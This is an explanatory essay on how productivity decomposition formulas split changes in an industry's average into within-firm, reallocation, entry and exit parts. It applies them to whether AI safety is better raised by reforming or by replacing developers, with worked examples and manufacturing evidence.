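# Reforming or replacing firms as the route to a better industry, and what this means for AI safety

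## The ways an industry's average can change

People who want a safer AI industry can press existing developers (the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models) to change how they work. They can also steer customers towards developers that are already safer, help safer new ones start, or try to force unsafe ones out. These efforts draw on the same money and political attention, and they can interfere with each other. For example, a rule strict enough to drive out a careless developer may also keep out a careful newcomer that can't afford to comply.

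Economists have studied a version of the choice between reforming and replacing firms since the early 1990s. Industries tend to become more productive over time, getting more output from the same labour, machines and materials. Economists wanted to know how much of this gain came from firms improving and how much came from better firms taking business from worse ones. They measure this with a decomposition, which splits the change in an industry's average exactly into parts credited to different groups of firms or kinds of change. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) credits Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) with the first full decomposition of this kind, for American manufacturing. Other researchers have since applied the method to pollution, and the arithmetic would also work for safety.

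### The share-weighted average

The industry's average weights each firm's score by the firm's share of the industry, so bigger firms count for more.

Suppose a town has three restaurants, and an inspector scores the hygiene of each kitchen out of 100. The first scores 90 and serves half of the town's restaurant meals. The second scores 70 and serves 30 percent of them, and the third scores 40 and serves the remaining 20 percent. The plain average is about 67, while the share-weighted average is 74 because the cleanest kitchen also serves the most meals. The share-weighted average is more useful to a diner because it describes the kitchen behind a typical meal.

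Melitz and Polanec don't specify what the score measures or what the shares are shares of, though output, employment and revenue are common choices. They require only that a change in the resulting average be meaningful. This condition matters for AI because the choice of shares affects what the average means. Weighting developers by their number of users gives the safety of the model behind a typical user's conversations, while weighting by revenue gives more influence to companies that sell mainly to businesses. Any average is a poor summary of the danger of a single catastrophic accident, because that danger depends mostly on the worst developer and good scores elsewhere do little to offset it. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about this kind of danger, so a rising average is worth having but addresses only part of the concern.

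### Four sources of change

We call a restaurant a survivor if it is open at both the start and the end of the next year. The town's average can change over that year for four reasons, which are easiest to consider one at a time, starting from 74 each time.

The second restaurant retrains its cooks and its score goes from 70 to 80. It serves 30 percent of the meals, so the town's average rises by three points, to 77. This is within-firm change, the part of the change in the average that comes from surviving firms getting better or worse.

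Alternatively, no kitchen gets cleaner, but the council makes restaurants post their scores in the window, and half of the third restaurant's diners switch to the first. The average rises to 79. Economists call it reallocation when business moves between surviving firms of different quality.

A new restaurant with a score of 95 opens and takes a tenth of each existing restaurant's trade. The average rises to about 76, and the gain counts as entry.

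The third restaurant could instead close, with its diners moving to the other two in proportion to the business each already has. The average then jumps to between 82 and 83, a change called exit. Researchers often add the entry and exit parts together and call the sum net entry.

Any of these changes can also lower the average. If the new restaurant had scored 50, the town's average would have fallen to about 72. If the best restaurant had closed instead of the worst, the average would have fallen to 58. Turnover helps only when the firms that arrive are better, or the firms that leave are worse, than some standard of comparison. Economists call that standard the reference level and disagree about where to set it.

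The four sources can also move the average in opposite directions. Suppose all three kitchens gain two points over the year, but the worst restaurant halves its prices and takes a fifth of the town's meals from the best one. The average falls from 74 to 66 even though every restaurant is cleaner, so an inspector who looked only at kitchens would miss the decline.

The same changes can be found among AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). If that decision reflects a stricter standard than the company used to apply, it is within-firm change. Users have also moved between firms. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than half of the users of AI assistants at the start of 2026 and 46.4 percent by 31 May, according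 to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Pearl reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026). A shift like this makes the average user safer only if the developers that gain share score higher on safety, on average, than the one that loses it.

Some people are trying to cause such shifts. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign that urges people to delete the app and boycott OpenAI over its power, influence and ambitions. The campaign could work in two ways. Users might leave for a safer competitor and stay there, which would be reallocation. Or OpenAI might change its conduct to win them back, which would count as within-firm change even though customers had caused it. The split therefore identifies where an improvement happened but not what caused it.

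### Plants, firms and products

So far we have treated a restaurant as one kitchen, one business and one menu. In most industries the equivalents don't match one to one, so the split between reform and replacement depends on which of them the researcher counts.

The US National Research Council's *What Is a Business?* (2007) distinguishes the establishment, a single physical location, from the firm, which may own hundreds of them. Economists usually call an establishment a plant if it is a factory. The line of business falls between the two and is a group of establishments under one owner that make the same basic product. The council gives the example of a new branch of Home Depot, the American hardware chain, which may be a new business for the city where it opens but is only a small expansion of an old firm for the country as a whole.

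Closures work the same way. When a steelmaker shuts its oldest mill and moves the work to a newer one it also owns, a researcher counting plants records an exit, while a researcher counting firms records a surviving firm that improved. Plant records will therefore usually show more replacement than firm records of the same industry, although takeovers have the opposite effect, because a company disappears while its plants carry on. Much of the evidence comes from plants, and a finding that industries improve by replacing plants would not show that they improve by replacing companies.

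Selection also happens among the products of surviving firms. Bernard, Redding and Schott (2010), in *Multiple-product firms and product switching*, studied how American manufacturers add and drop products, which AI developers do constantly. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, and the great majority of use had shifted to the newer GPT-5.2. A count of models would record a large reallocation from old to new, followed by the exit of a model with almost no share left, while a count of developers would show only a change within OpenAI. The exit was also partial, because OpenAI made no change at that point to the separate service through which programmers use its models. A count of released models would miss the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, because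 a model that never reaches the public neither enters nor exits.

A government can likewise force out a product without forcing out the firm that makes it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an episode that Rozenshtein examined in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic had no means of limiting Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June and the company began restoring access. The two products were thus forced out for less than three weeks, while Anthropic counts as a surviving firm throughout. A researcher who compared the start of June with the end of July would find both models present each time and record no exit.

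Changes of ownership are the hardest to classify as reform or replacement. Character Technologies, the company behind the AI companion service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December it named a winning bidder, which offered more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer intends to keep the service running and preserve adult users' accounts and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s will not be transferred. The sale still needs a court's approval. If it goes through, the old company will leave the business, but most of what its users dealt with will continue under another owner.

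Statistical offices have rules for such cases, but the rules differ with their purpose. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts the end of a business as a death only if no other enterprise is involved, which excludes mergers, takeovers and break-ups (*Glossary:Enterprise death*, 2021). The National Research Council, which is concerned with competition in a market, agrees that a change of legal owner alone should not count as one firm leaving and another entering. But it treats a merger of two competitors as a form of exit, because it leaves one fewer independent business, even if every factory keeps running. It also counts an established company that moves into a new market as an entrant there. Under this approach, an established search engine company enters the industry when it starts training AI models, and a developer leaves it when it stops training models and resells other people's,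 even if its business is doing well.

The choice of group has the same effect as the choice of unit. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), a study of Chinese state-owned industry, counts newly state-owned plants as entrants to the state sector, even though they may have been running for years. The OECD working paper *Business Dynamics in Europe* warns that the difficulty of telling real entry and exit from mergers, sales and changes of legal form can substantially affect results.

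For AI, the developer seems to be the right unit of analysis for most purposes, because the disagreement is about whether organisations can change. But a regulator who can block a model without acting against the company may care more about models.

### Why the evidence comes from productivity and pollution

To split a change in this way, a researcher needs scores and shares for the same businesses at two or more dates, preferably over many years. Few kinds of performance have left such records. They exist for productivity because government statisticians were already surveying businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau links its yearly snapshots of businesses into a history of each establishment going back to 1976, matching them by identification number and, with some guesswork, by name and address. The idea that growth involves replacement is much older than these files, and the economist Joseph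 Schumpeter named it "creative destruction" in 1942. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan explain in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001) that the new development was data that let economists follow individual producers and connect their fortunes to the growth of the whole industry. Environmental agencies have built up comparable records of individual plants' emissions. Researchers can combine these with output data to calculate each plant's emissions intensity, its pollution per unit of output, but nobody has decades of safety scores for AI developers.

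The two bodies of evidence are not equally good guides to safety. Productivity mostly benefits the firm that has it. A more productive firm can charge less or earn more, so firms have their own reasons to improve. Customers move towards the more productive firms without knowing or caring why their prices are lower. Melitz and Polanec note that in many of the theoretical models behind this research, a firm's market share depends partly on its productivity.

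Pollution mostly harms other people. A factory owner pays to cut emissions, but the benefit goes to people downwind, so the owner has little reason to act and customers have little reason to reward it, unless a law, a tax or public anger gives them one. Some AI failures hurt the developer, while others mostly hurt outsiders. If a coding assistant deletes a client's files, the developer may lose the client, which gives it some commercial reason to prevent such failures. If a model helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. The risks that people fear most from AI are of this second kind, so pollution is the closer comparison. It is still a loose comparison, because an instrument can measure sulphur from a chimney, whereas an AI developer's safety score rests largely on judgement, and the worst outcomes haven't happened yet.

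### Three positions

People who favour reform want to change existing developers. These companies already have the engineers, computing power and customers, so any improvement in their conduct quickly reaches many users. The position depends on the belief that pressure from the law, staff or the public can change a large company's core activities as well as what it publishes about itself.

The case for replacement starts from doubt about whether existing firms can change. Organisations tend to change their core features slowly and at some risk to their survival, which organisational researchers call structural inertia. If this inertia is strong among AI developers, a safer industry has to come from new companies and from the failure or closure of some old ones.

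Economists have a version of this disagreement about technology. Foster and colleagues describe one family of theories in which only new plants can adopt a new technology, so growth has to come through entry and exit, and another in which old plants can retool. For AI, the corresponding question is whether an established developer can add careful practices or whether a developer must have them from its founding. Advocates of replacement must also show that the newcomers would be safer and would stay safer once they are large. They also need to explain what would happen to a failed developer's models, which somebody else may buy, as the Character.AI auction shows.

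A third group would move business towards the better companies through published ratings, government purchasing or liability rules, which doesn't require reforming companies or creating new ones. This works only if developers differ enough in safety to matter, and if customers can see the difference and will act on it, which is doubtful where the harm falls on someone else. It may also do little to prevent a catastrophe, since a reckless developer with a small market share can still cause one.

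All three raise the question of how far the record of past improvement can guide a choice about the future. If nearly all the progress in an industry came from surviving firms getting better, that might mean that reform works well. It might equally mean that nobody had seriously tried to close the worst firms, or that the survivors improved because they expected to be closed if they did not.

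## How the split is calculated and why the formulas disagree

Estimates of how much surviving producers add to an industry's productivity growth vary widely. Foster and colleagues compared studies of the United States, Taiwan, Colombia and Israel. The within-plant part, which measures this contribution, ranged from 23 to 100 percent of growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and materials combined). For labour productivity (output per worker or per hour), the range was 79 to 120 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent because other parts can be negative. The estimates vary partly because countries and decades differ, and partly because economists use several formulas for the same split, which can give opposite answers about whether new firms helped or hurt.

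### An industry of three firms

A small example is enough to make the formulas disagree. Firms A and B survive, X leaves and E arrives.

| Firm | Share at start | Score at start | Share at end | Score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 0.4 | 50 |
| B | 0.3 | 60 | 0.4 | 66 |
| X | 0.2 | 20 | – | – |
| E | – | – | 0.2 | 55 |

In symbols, $s_{it}$ is the share of firm $i$ at date $t$ and $\varphi_{it}$ is its score, with $t = 1$ at the start and $t = 2$ at the end. The industry's average is

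$$\Phi_t = \sum_i s_{it}\,\varphi_{it}$$

where the shares at each date add up to 1. Here $\Phi_1$ is 42 and $\Phi_2$ is 57.4, so the change, $\Delta\Phi$, is 15.4 points. Every formula below divides up those 15.4 points. The letters $S$, $E$ and $X$ under a summation sign mean that the sum runs over the survivors, the entrants or the exiting firms.

Productivity researchers usually take $\varphi$ to be the logarithm of productivity, so small differences in $\varphi$ are roughly percentage differences in productivity. The algebra also works with plain points.

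### The original formula had no reference level

Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992), in *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants*, used this split:

$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_{S} s_{i1}(\varphi_{i2}-\varphi_{i1}) + \sum_{S}(s_{i2}-s_{i1})\,\varphi_{i2} + \sum_{E} s_{i2}\,\varphi_{i2} - \sum_{X} s_{i1}\,\varphi_{i1}$$

The first term, within-firm change, is each survivor's improvement multiplied by its starting share, summed across survivors. It is the rise that would have occurred if no survivor's share had changed. In the example it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.8 points. The second term, reallocation, is the change in each survivor's share multiplied by its final score, which comes to 1.6 points. Entry is the entrants' share times their score, 0.2 × 55 = 11 points. Exit is the departing firms' share times their score, with a minus sign, which comes to −4 points.

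So the formula counts the worst firm's departure as a loss of 4 points. As long as scores are positive, it counts any departure as a loss and any arrival as a gain, because it doesn't compare the firms with anything. The numbers also depend on where the scale starts. If the graders added 100 to every score, the firms would be the same, but entry would become +31 and exit −24. The two still add up to 7 because E took exactly the share that X gave up. If the shares had differed, the total would have changed too.

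Baily and colleagues reported only the sum of entry and exit, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. As Foster and colleagues point out, the formula generally gives non-zero figures for reallocation and net entry even if every plant has the same, unchanging productivity.

### Choosing a reference level

The repair uses the fact that shares add up to 1 at both dates. One can therefore subtract any fixed number $R$ from every score without altering the total:

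$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_i \left[s_{i2}(\varphi_{i2}-R) - s_{i1}(\varphi_{i1}-R)\right]$$

With a reference level $R$, an entrant counts as raising the average only if it scores above $R$, and an exit only if the departing firm scored below $R$. The formula of Baily and colleagues is the special case where $R$ is zero.

Foster and colleagues set $R$ to the industry's average at the start, $\Phi_1$:

$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_{S} s_{i1}\,\Delta\varphi_i + \sum_{S}\Delta s_i\,(\varphi_{i1}-\Phi_1) + \sum_{S}\Delta s_i\,\Delta\varphi_i + \sum_{E} s_{i2}(\varphi_{i2}-\Phi_1) - \sum_{X} s_{i1}(\varphi_{i1}-\Phi_1)$$

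Here $\Delta s_i$ and $\Delta\varphi_i$ are the changes in a survivor's share and score. Within-firm change is 6.8 again. Reallocation is 2.0 because a tenth of the market shifted from A, which was slightly below the old average, to B, which was well above it. Entry is 0.2 × (55 − 42) = +2.6, and exit is now a gain, 0.2 × (42 − 20) = +4.4.

The third sum, the cross term, is positive when the firms that improve most also grow, and negative when they shrink. A improved by 10 points while losing a tenth of the market, which gives −1. B improved by 6 while gaining a tenth, which gives +0.6, so the cross term is −0.4. The term depends on reform and reallocation happening in the same firm, so researchers who want to count it under one or the other have to make a judgement.

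The approach named after Griliches and Regev (1992), in *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry*, gets rid of the cross term by averaging. Write $\bar{s}_i$ for a firm's average share over the two dates, $\bar{\varphi}_i$ for its average score, and $\bar{\Phi}$ for the midpoint between the industry's two averages, here 49.7. Then

$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_{S}\bar{s}_i\,\Delta\varphi_i + \sum_{S}\Delta s_i\,(\bar{\varphi}_i-\bar{\Phi}) + \sum_{E} s_{i2}(\varphi_{i2}-\bar{\Phi}) - \sum_{X} s_{i1}(\varphi_{i1}-\bar{\Phi})$$

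This gives 6.6 for within-firm change, 1.8 for reallocation, 1.06 for entry and 5.94 for exit. The averaging spreads the cross term over the first two parts, so the within-firm figure includes a little of the effect of firms growing and shrinking.

$R$ can also be set to the average score of the exiting firms, on the reasoning that new firms take their place. *Frontier Firms, Inefficiency and Productivity Dynamics*, a set of slides by Zeng (2019), presents this formula alongside others. In the example, that average is 20, so entry contributes 7 points and exit contributes nothing.

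### Comparing each group with the survivors

A different line of work started from a snapshot. The telecommunications study by Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, split the average at a single date into two pieces:

$$\Phi_t = \bar{\varphi}_t + \sum_i (s_{it}-\bar{s}_t)(\varphi_{it}-\bar{\varphi}_t)$$

Here $\bar{\varphi}_t$ is the average score with every firm counted equally, and $\bar{s}_t$ is the average share, which is 1 divided by the number of firms. Economists call the sum the covariance, though strictly it is the covariance times the number of firms. The sum is positive when better firms tend to be bigger. Olley and Pakes found that productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants.

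The snapshot doesn't account for entry and exit. Over the course of the example, the plain average rises from 40 to 57 and the covariance falls from 2 to 0.4. Among the survivors, business moved from the worse firm to the better one. The covariance fell because X left, but the fall could be misread as business moving towards worse firms. A firm that is both bad and small raises the covariance, so when it closes, the covariance drops even though the industry improves. Maliranta and Määttänen (2015), in *An augmented static Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, developed a version that separates out what entering and exiting firms contribute to the covariance.

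Melitz and Polanec adapted the snapshot to follow an industry over time. They first treat the survivors, the entrants and the exiting firms as three blocks. Let $s_{E2}$ be the entrants' combined share at the end and $s_{X1}$ the exiting firms' combined share at the start. Let $\Phi_{S1}$, $\Phi_{S2}$, $\Phi_{E2}$ and $\Phi_{X1}$ be each block's own share-weighted average at the date shown. Then

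$$\Delta\Phi = (\Phi_{S2}-\Phi_{S1}) + s_{E2}(\Phi_{E2}-\Phi_{S2}) + s_{X1}(\Phi_{S1}-\Phi_{X1})$$

and the survivors' part splits again into the change in their plain average and the change in their covariance:

$$\Phi_{S2}-\Phi_{S1} = \Delta\bar{\varphi}_S + \Delta\mathrm{cov}_S$$

Among the survivors, shares must add up to 1, so A starts with 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B with 0.375, and both end with 0.5. Their weighted average rises from 47.5 to 58, a gain of 10.5. Of that gain, 8 comes from the plain average (from 50 to 58) and 2.5 from the covariance. Entry contributes 0.2 × (55 − 58) = −0.6, and exit contributes 0.2 × (47.5 − 20) = +5.5.

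| Formula | Entrants must beat | Exiting firms must fall below | Survivors improving | Reallocation | Cross term | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 1.6 | – | +11.0 | −4.0 |
| Foster and colleagues | 42 | 42 | 6.8 | 2.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| Griliches and Regev | 49.7 | 49.7 | 6.6 | 1.8 | – | +1.06 | +5.94 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 58 | 47.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | – | −0.6 | +5.5 |

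### Why the sign of entry flips

Each of the four rows adds up to 15.4 and describes the same firms. E's score is 55 in every row, which is well above the industry's starting average, a bit above the midpoint, and below the 58 that the survivors had reached by the time E was competing with them. Whether E helped depends on which of these three figures its score is compared with.

Melitz and Polanec justify their choice with a counterfactual. If E had never opened and its customers had gone to A and B in proportion to their size, the final average would have been 58 instead of 57.4, so E's presence lowered it by 0.6. Likewise, without X, the average in the starting year would have been 47.5 instead of 42. Zeng derives the entry term by subtracting the change in an imaginary industry without the entrants from the actual change, and derives the exit term the same way, using an imaginary industry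 without the exiting firms.

Their strongest argument is a thought experiment. Suppose every firm scores 50 at the start, every firm including the new ones scores 60 at the end, and a fifth of the market passes from firms that close to firms that open. The average rises by 10 points, as it would have if no firm had entered or left. But Foster and colleagues' formula gives entry 2 of the 10 points, because the entrants score 60 and the starting average was 50. The Griliches-Regev formula gives 1 point to entry and 1 to exit. Melitz and Polanec's formula gives nothing to either. In general, if all firms improve by $\gamma$, the two older formulas give net entry $s_E\gamma$ and $(s_E+s_X)\gamma/2$ respectively, where $s_E$ and $s_X$ are the market shares of the entering and exiting firms.

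In the example, entrants take over exactly the share $s$ that exiting firms gave up. Whenever this happens, any formula with a single reference level $R$ gives net entry of $s(\Phi_{E2}-\Phi_{X1})$, because $R$ cancels out. Net entry is therefore 7.0 in each of the first three rows of the table, although the formulas divide it differently between entry and exit. The Melitz-Polanec figure is lower by $s(\Phi_{S2}-\Phi_{S1})$, the replaced share times the survivors' improvement. Here that is 0.2 × 10.5 = 2.1, which leaves 4.9.

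The dispute is about how to treat general progress. E is 35 points better than X was, but over the same period the survivors improved by 10.5 points without being replaced. The older formulas attribute all 35 points to replacement, while Melitz and Polanec subtract the survivors' gain and attribute 24.5. They call the older results biased, which seems right if the question is whether an industry should replace firms or keep them, since the firms it keeps would also have had time to improve. But the word is harsh if a historian only wants to know how much of the improvement since the start date came from firms that did not exist then.

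### American manufacturing, 1977 to 1987

Foster and colleagues applied two of these formulas to data on American manufacturing plants. Multifactor productivity in the average industry grew by 10.2 percent over the ten years. By their own formula, 48 percent of this growth came from within plants, −8 percent from reallocation, 34 percent from the cross term and 26 percent from net entry. A version of the Griliches-Regev formula gave 65 percent within plants, 10 percent from reallocation and 25 percent from net entry.

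The two methods give almost identical results for net entry. Entrants had 21 percent of output at the end and exiting plants had 22 percent at the start, so the reference level nearly cancels out and the two formulas were almost bound to give the same answer. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the result is robust than Foster and colleagues take it to be.

Foster and colleagues give a better reason for taking the 26 percent seriously. If plants had opened and closed at random, regardless of productivity, net entry would have accounted for about the same share of growth as of output, a little over a fifth. The actual figure is higher, so they conclude that replacement contributed more than its size would suggest. But by the same reasoning, random turnover would have produced most of the 26 percent.

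Their published averages can be put through the Melitz-Polanec formula as a check. If the average productivity of surviving plants in 1977 is set at 1.00, the plants that were going to close stood at 0.96. By 1987 the survivors had reached 1.10 and the entrants 1.09. The formula therefore makes the contribution of entry slightly negative and that of exit positive, for a combined total of roughly 6 percent of growth. Because the published averages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 percent. For output per hour, where the closing plants were much further behind, net entry's share of growth drops from 29 percent to about 11 percent. The claim that a quarter of American productivity growth came from replacing plants thus depends heavily on the choice of reference level.

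### Slovenia, 1995 to 2000

The formulas disagree more when surviving firms improve quickly, as Slovenia's manufacturers did in the late 1990s. Reforms in the late 1980s and early 1990s had freed prices and wages, made it easier to start firms and privatised state-owned ones. Output and labour productivity fell sharply at first, then grew fast. Melitz and Polanec used accounts covering the whole manufacturing sector. Between 1995 and 2000, the number of firms rose from 3,867 to 4,580, as 1,903 entered and 1,191 left. Labour productivity rose by 50.3 log points, or about 65 percent. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is close to 1 percent for small changes.

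| Formula | Survivors | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | 34.5 | +9.9 | +6.0 |
| Griliches and Regev | 34.7 | +4.1 | +11.6 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 44.9 | −2.3 | +7.7 |

Depending on the formula, new firms either supplied a fifth of the country's productivity gain or slightly reduced it. Entrants were less productive than survivors in every year of the study, so they lowered the average each year. One formula still credits them with nearly 10 points because it counts progress that the survivors were also making.

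The choice of formula also changes the estimated contribution of reallocation. Under Melitz and Polanec's method, the shift of workers towards the more productive survivors added 12 log points, about a quarter of the whole gain in labour productivity. Under the older formulas, it added around 4. For multifactor productivity, the contribution of entry is positive under all three formulas, ranging from 2.6 to 10.1 log points out of 37.8. New firms used less machinery per worker than survivors, which lowered their relative labour productivity, but their multifactor productivity was about the same.

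### The time span

After one year, the three formulas put the contribution of Slovenia's entrants between −2.2 and −2.9 log points. The wide gap between their results for 2000 built up gradually, because each further year of general improvement raised the survivors further above the 1995 average.

Longer spans also capture more turnover. In the American studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants opened within the past year held 1 percent of employment, while those opened within the past ten years held 26 percent. This helps explain why research on yearly changes usually finds that entry and exit hardly matter and research on decades finds that they matter a lot. Baily and colleagues studied 23 industries at five-year intervals. They put net entry at 0.01 points out of 7.17 for 1972–77 and concluded that it plays only a small role over that horizon.

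Entrants also get better as they age. In Slovenia, one-year-old entrants trailed the survivors by nearly 70 log points, whereas all entrants over a five-year period trailed by about 10. Weak newcomers close and the others learn, and Foster and colleagues found signs of both in the American data. Baily and colleagues found that American plants born between 1972 and 1977, if they lasted, were above average by 1987. The formulas count all of that later learning as entry, because these plants did not exist at the start date. If the plants had opened a year before the start date instead of a year after, the formulas would have counted their learning as within-firm change. Likewise, if an AI developer were founded just after the first set of safety scores, all its later reforms would count as entry.

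Exiting firms have the opposite problem. Griliches and Regev found that Israeli firms that were going to close already had lower productivity several years earlier, a pattern they called the "shadow of death". The gap presumably widens as closure approaches. A one-year comparison measures every exiting firm in its last year, while a five-year comparison measures many of them when they are still doing fairly well. The Slovenian firms that closed within a year were about 50 log points less productive than the survivors at the start of the period, and those that closed within five years were about 35 log points less productive.

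### Booms and recessions

The percentages vary with the business cycle. Using the Griliches-Regev version of the formula, Foster and colleagues found that net entry accounted for 25 percent of multifactor productivity growth in 1977–82, which ended in a deep recession; 14 percent in the recovery of 1982–87; and 34 percent in 1987–92, when growth was weak again. They infer that reallocation, including entry and exit, contributes more in downturns.

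That inference needs care, because net entry's share of growth can rise when total growth falls. Total growth was 2.7 percent in the recession period of 1977–82 and 7.3 percent in the recovery of 1982–87. Net entry added about 0.7 percentage points in the first period and 1.0 in the second, so replacement didn't speed up in the recession. Net entry's share was higher because measured growth within surviving plants collapsed, since a half-idle factory that keeps most of its staff looks unproductive even if nothing about it has got worse.

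The original formula gives different results again. Baily and colleagues found that net entry added 0.95 points in 1977–82 and subtracted 1.05 in 1982–87. They explain that fewer new plants opened and more weak ones closed in the recession, while below-average newcomers pulled the industry down in good years. This may be true, but their formula has no reference level, so the net figure also changes whenever entrants take a larger or smaller share than exiting plants gave up. Comparisons are safest when they start and end at similar points in the business cycle, which is why Foster and colleagues put most weight on 1977–87.

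### What the shares are shares of

When productivity is measured as output per hour, an economist can weight plants by their output or by their hours. In the American data, this choice had little effect on the net entry term but a large effect on the others. Under Foster and colleagues' own formula, within-plant change accounted for 45 percent of labour productivity growth with output weights and 77 percent with hours weights. The cross term went from +37 percent with output weights to −14 percent with hours weights.

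In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, many American steel plants re-equipped and shed workers, so their output per hour rose as their share of the industry's hours fell. With hours as weights, 93 percent of the industry's labour productivity growth came from within plants, and the cross term was −23 percent. The cross term was negative because labour moved away from the plants that improved most, which had improved partly by needing fewer hours of work.

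Baldwin and Gu (2006), in *Competition, Firm Turnover and Productivity Growth*, argue against using labour weights to study competition, because firms compete for customers, and holding each firm's share of workers fixed still lets its share of sales change. Suppose two firms each have 50 workers making 10 units apiece, and one doubles its output per worker. Its share of the workers is still half, so the usual method attributes the whole rise in average output per worker, from 10 to 15, to within-firm change. But the improved firm now makes two thirds of the goods. If the two had kept equal sales, the slower firm would have needed twice as many workers as the faster one, and the average would have risen only to 13.3. On this view, a third of the gain came from sales shifting to the improved firm.

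Their method attributes about 70 percent of labour productivity growth in Canadian manufacturing to changes in market share, including entry and exit, in both 1979–89 and 1989–99. They call the usual formulas tautologies, true as algebra, and criticise the labels people attach to the terms. In *Measuring Aggregate Productivity Growth Using Plant-level Data*, Petrin and Levinsohn (2011) go further and replace the share-weighted average with a measure built from the value of final demand and spending on labour and capital. They too find that reallocation's share of growth differs markedly from the usual figures.

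Safety scores avoid the problem Baldwin and Gu describe, because a developer's market share doesn't rise automatically with its score. But the split still depends on the scale used. Logarithms stretch the bottom of a scale, so a very bad firm looks further from the rest. When Melitz and Polanec recalculated the Slovenian labour figures in levels instead of logarithms, the contribution of exit fell from 7.7 to 4.4 percentage points, while total growth barely changed. A grader makes the same kind of choice when deciding that the gap between 10 and 20 is worth more than the gap between 80 and 90.

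### Errors in the records

If a clerk records too many hours for a plant in one year, its output per hour looks too low and its share of the industry's hours looks too high. If the clerk records too few, the errors reverse. In either case, share and productivity appear to move in opposite directions. Foster and colleagues point out that this makes the cross term in their formula too negative and the within-plant part too large. When plants are weighted by output instead of hours, an error in output shifts share and productivity in the same direction, so the cross term is too high and the within-plant part too low.

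Averaging the two dates, as the Griliches-Regev formula does, dampens these errors. It also gives more consistent results. Within-plant change is between 64 and 70 percent for every combination of productivity measure and weight that Foster and colleagues tried over 1977–87. They still argue against attributing the differences to error. Output per worker should be least affected by bad records, since plants count workers more reliably than hours, yet it shows the same pattern as output per hour. Some steel plants really did become more productive by shrinking, and averaging obscures this along with the errors.

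Data errors can also show changes that didn't happen. Baily and colleagues warn that a plant whose recorded figure is too low one year will seem to improve sharply the next. They left out the few plants whose productivity was extremely far from their industry's average, many of which were just opening or closing. They also left out plants for which the Census Bureau had filled in missing data, and say they may have undercounted small entrants as a result. Random errors partly cancel across thousands of plants, but in an industry of six or seven AI developers, one grade that is too high can change the sign of a term.

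### Which formula suits which question

Melitz and Polanec's reference levels are the right ones for choosing between reforming and replacing firms. Someone deciding whether to back a newcomer wants to know whether it will be better than the established firms of its own time, rather than better than those firms were five years earlier. The exit term is harder to apply to policy because it assumes that the departing firm's business would have gone to the survivors in proportion to their size, but customers of a careless firm may well prefer another careless one.

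Their split of the survivors' gain is less suitable for a small industry. The plain average counts a firm with 2 percent of the market as much as one with 60 percent, so a reform at a tiny firm can dominate it. The covariance can also change when no customer moves. If A and B had kept their starting shares in the example, the covariance would still have risen by 0.5 because the larger firm improved more. A variant by the economists Diewert and Fox, which Zeng sets out, keeps the same entry and exit terms but weights each survivor's improvement by its average share among the survivors. It gives 8.25 for improvement and 2.25 for reallocation, and is probably the better choice for studying AI developers.

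Foster and colleagues' formula suits the historical question of how much an industry has improved since the start date, and how much of that improvement is due to firms that weren't in it then. It also suits the question of whether improving firms grow, because it is the only formula here that shows the cross term separately. When the records are poor, the Griliches-Regev version gives steadier numbers, with some loss of clarity. If a researcher has good snapshots but can't follow firms from one to the next, only the Pakes and Olley method will work, and it can't measure the effects of entry or exit. The original formula is mainly useful for reading older papers.

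Whichever formula researchers choose, they should publish each group's average and share alongside the result. A reader can then recalculate the contributions of entry and exit under any of the other formulas from six numbers: the survivors' average at both dates, and the average and combined share of the entrants and of the exiting firms.

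## The case for reforming existing firms

Reform has an advantage because existing firms employ most workers. In 2003–13, firms less than five years old had about 15 percent of employment in American private business outside farming, and older firms had the other 85 percent, according to Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow in *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2016). If an average safety score were weighted by these shares, a 2-point improvement at every older firm would raise it by 1.7 points. Young firms would have to score more than 11 points above the older ones to add as much. A newcomer may also need years to acquire the staff, equipment and customers that an older firm already has.

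None of this helps unless existing firms do improve. Hsieh and Klenow argue in *The Reallocation Myth* that only about a quarter of recent American productivity growth comes from Schumpeter's creative destruction, in which a firm with a better product takes business from a firm with a worse one. They think most of the rest comes from firms improving products they already sell. Many economists have instead pictured growth as creative destruction.

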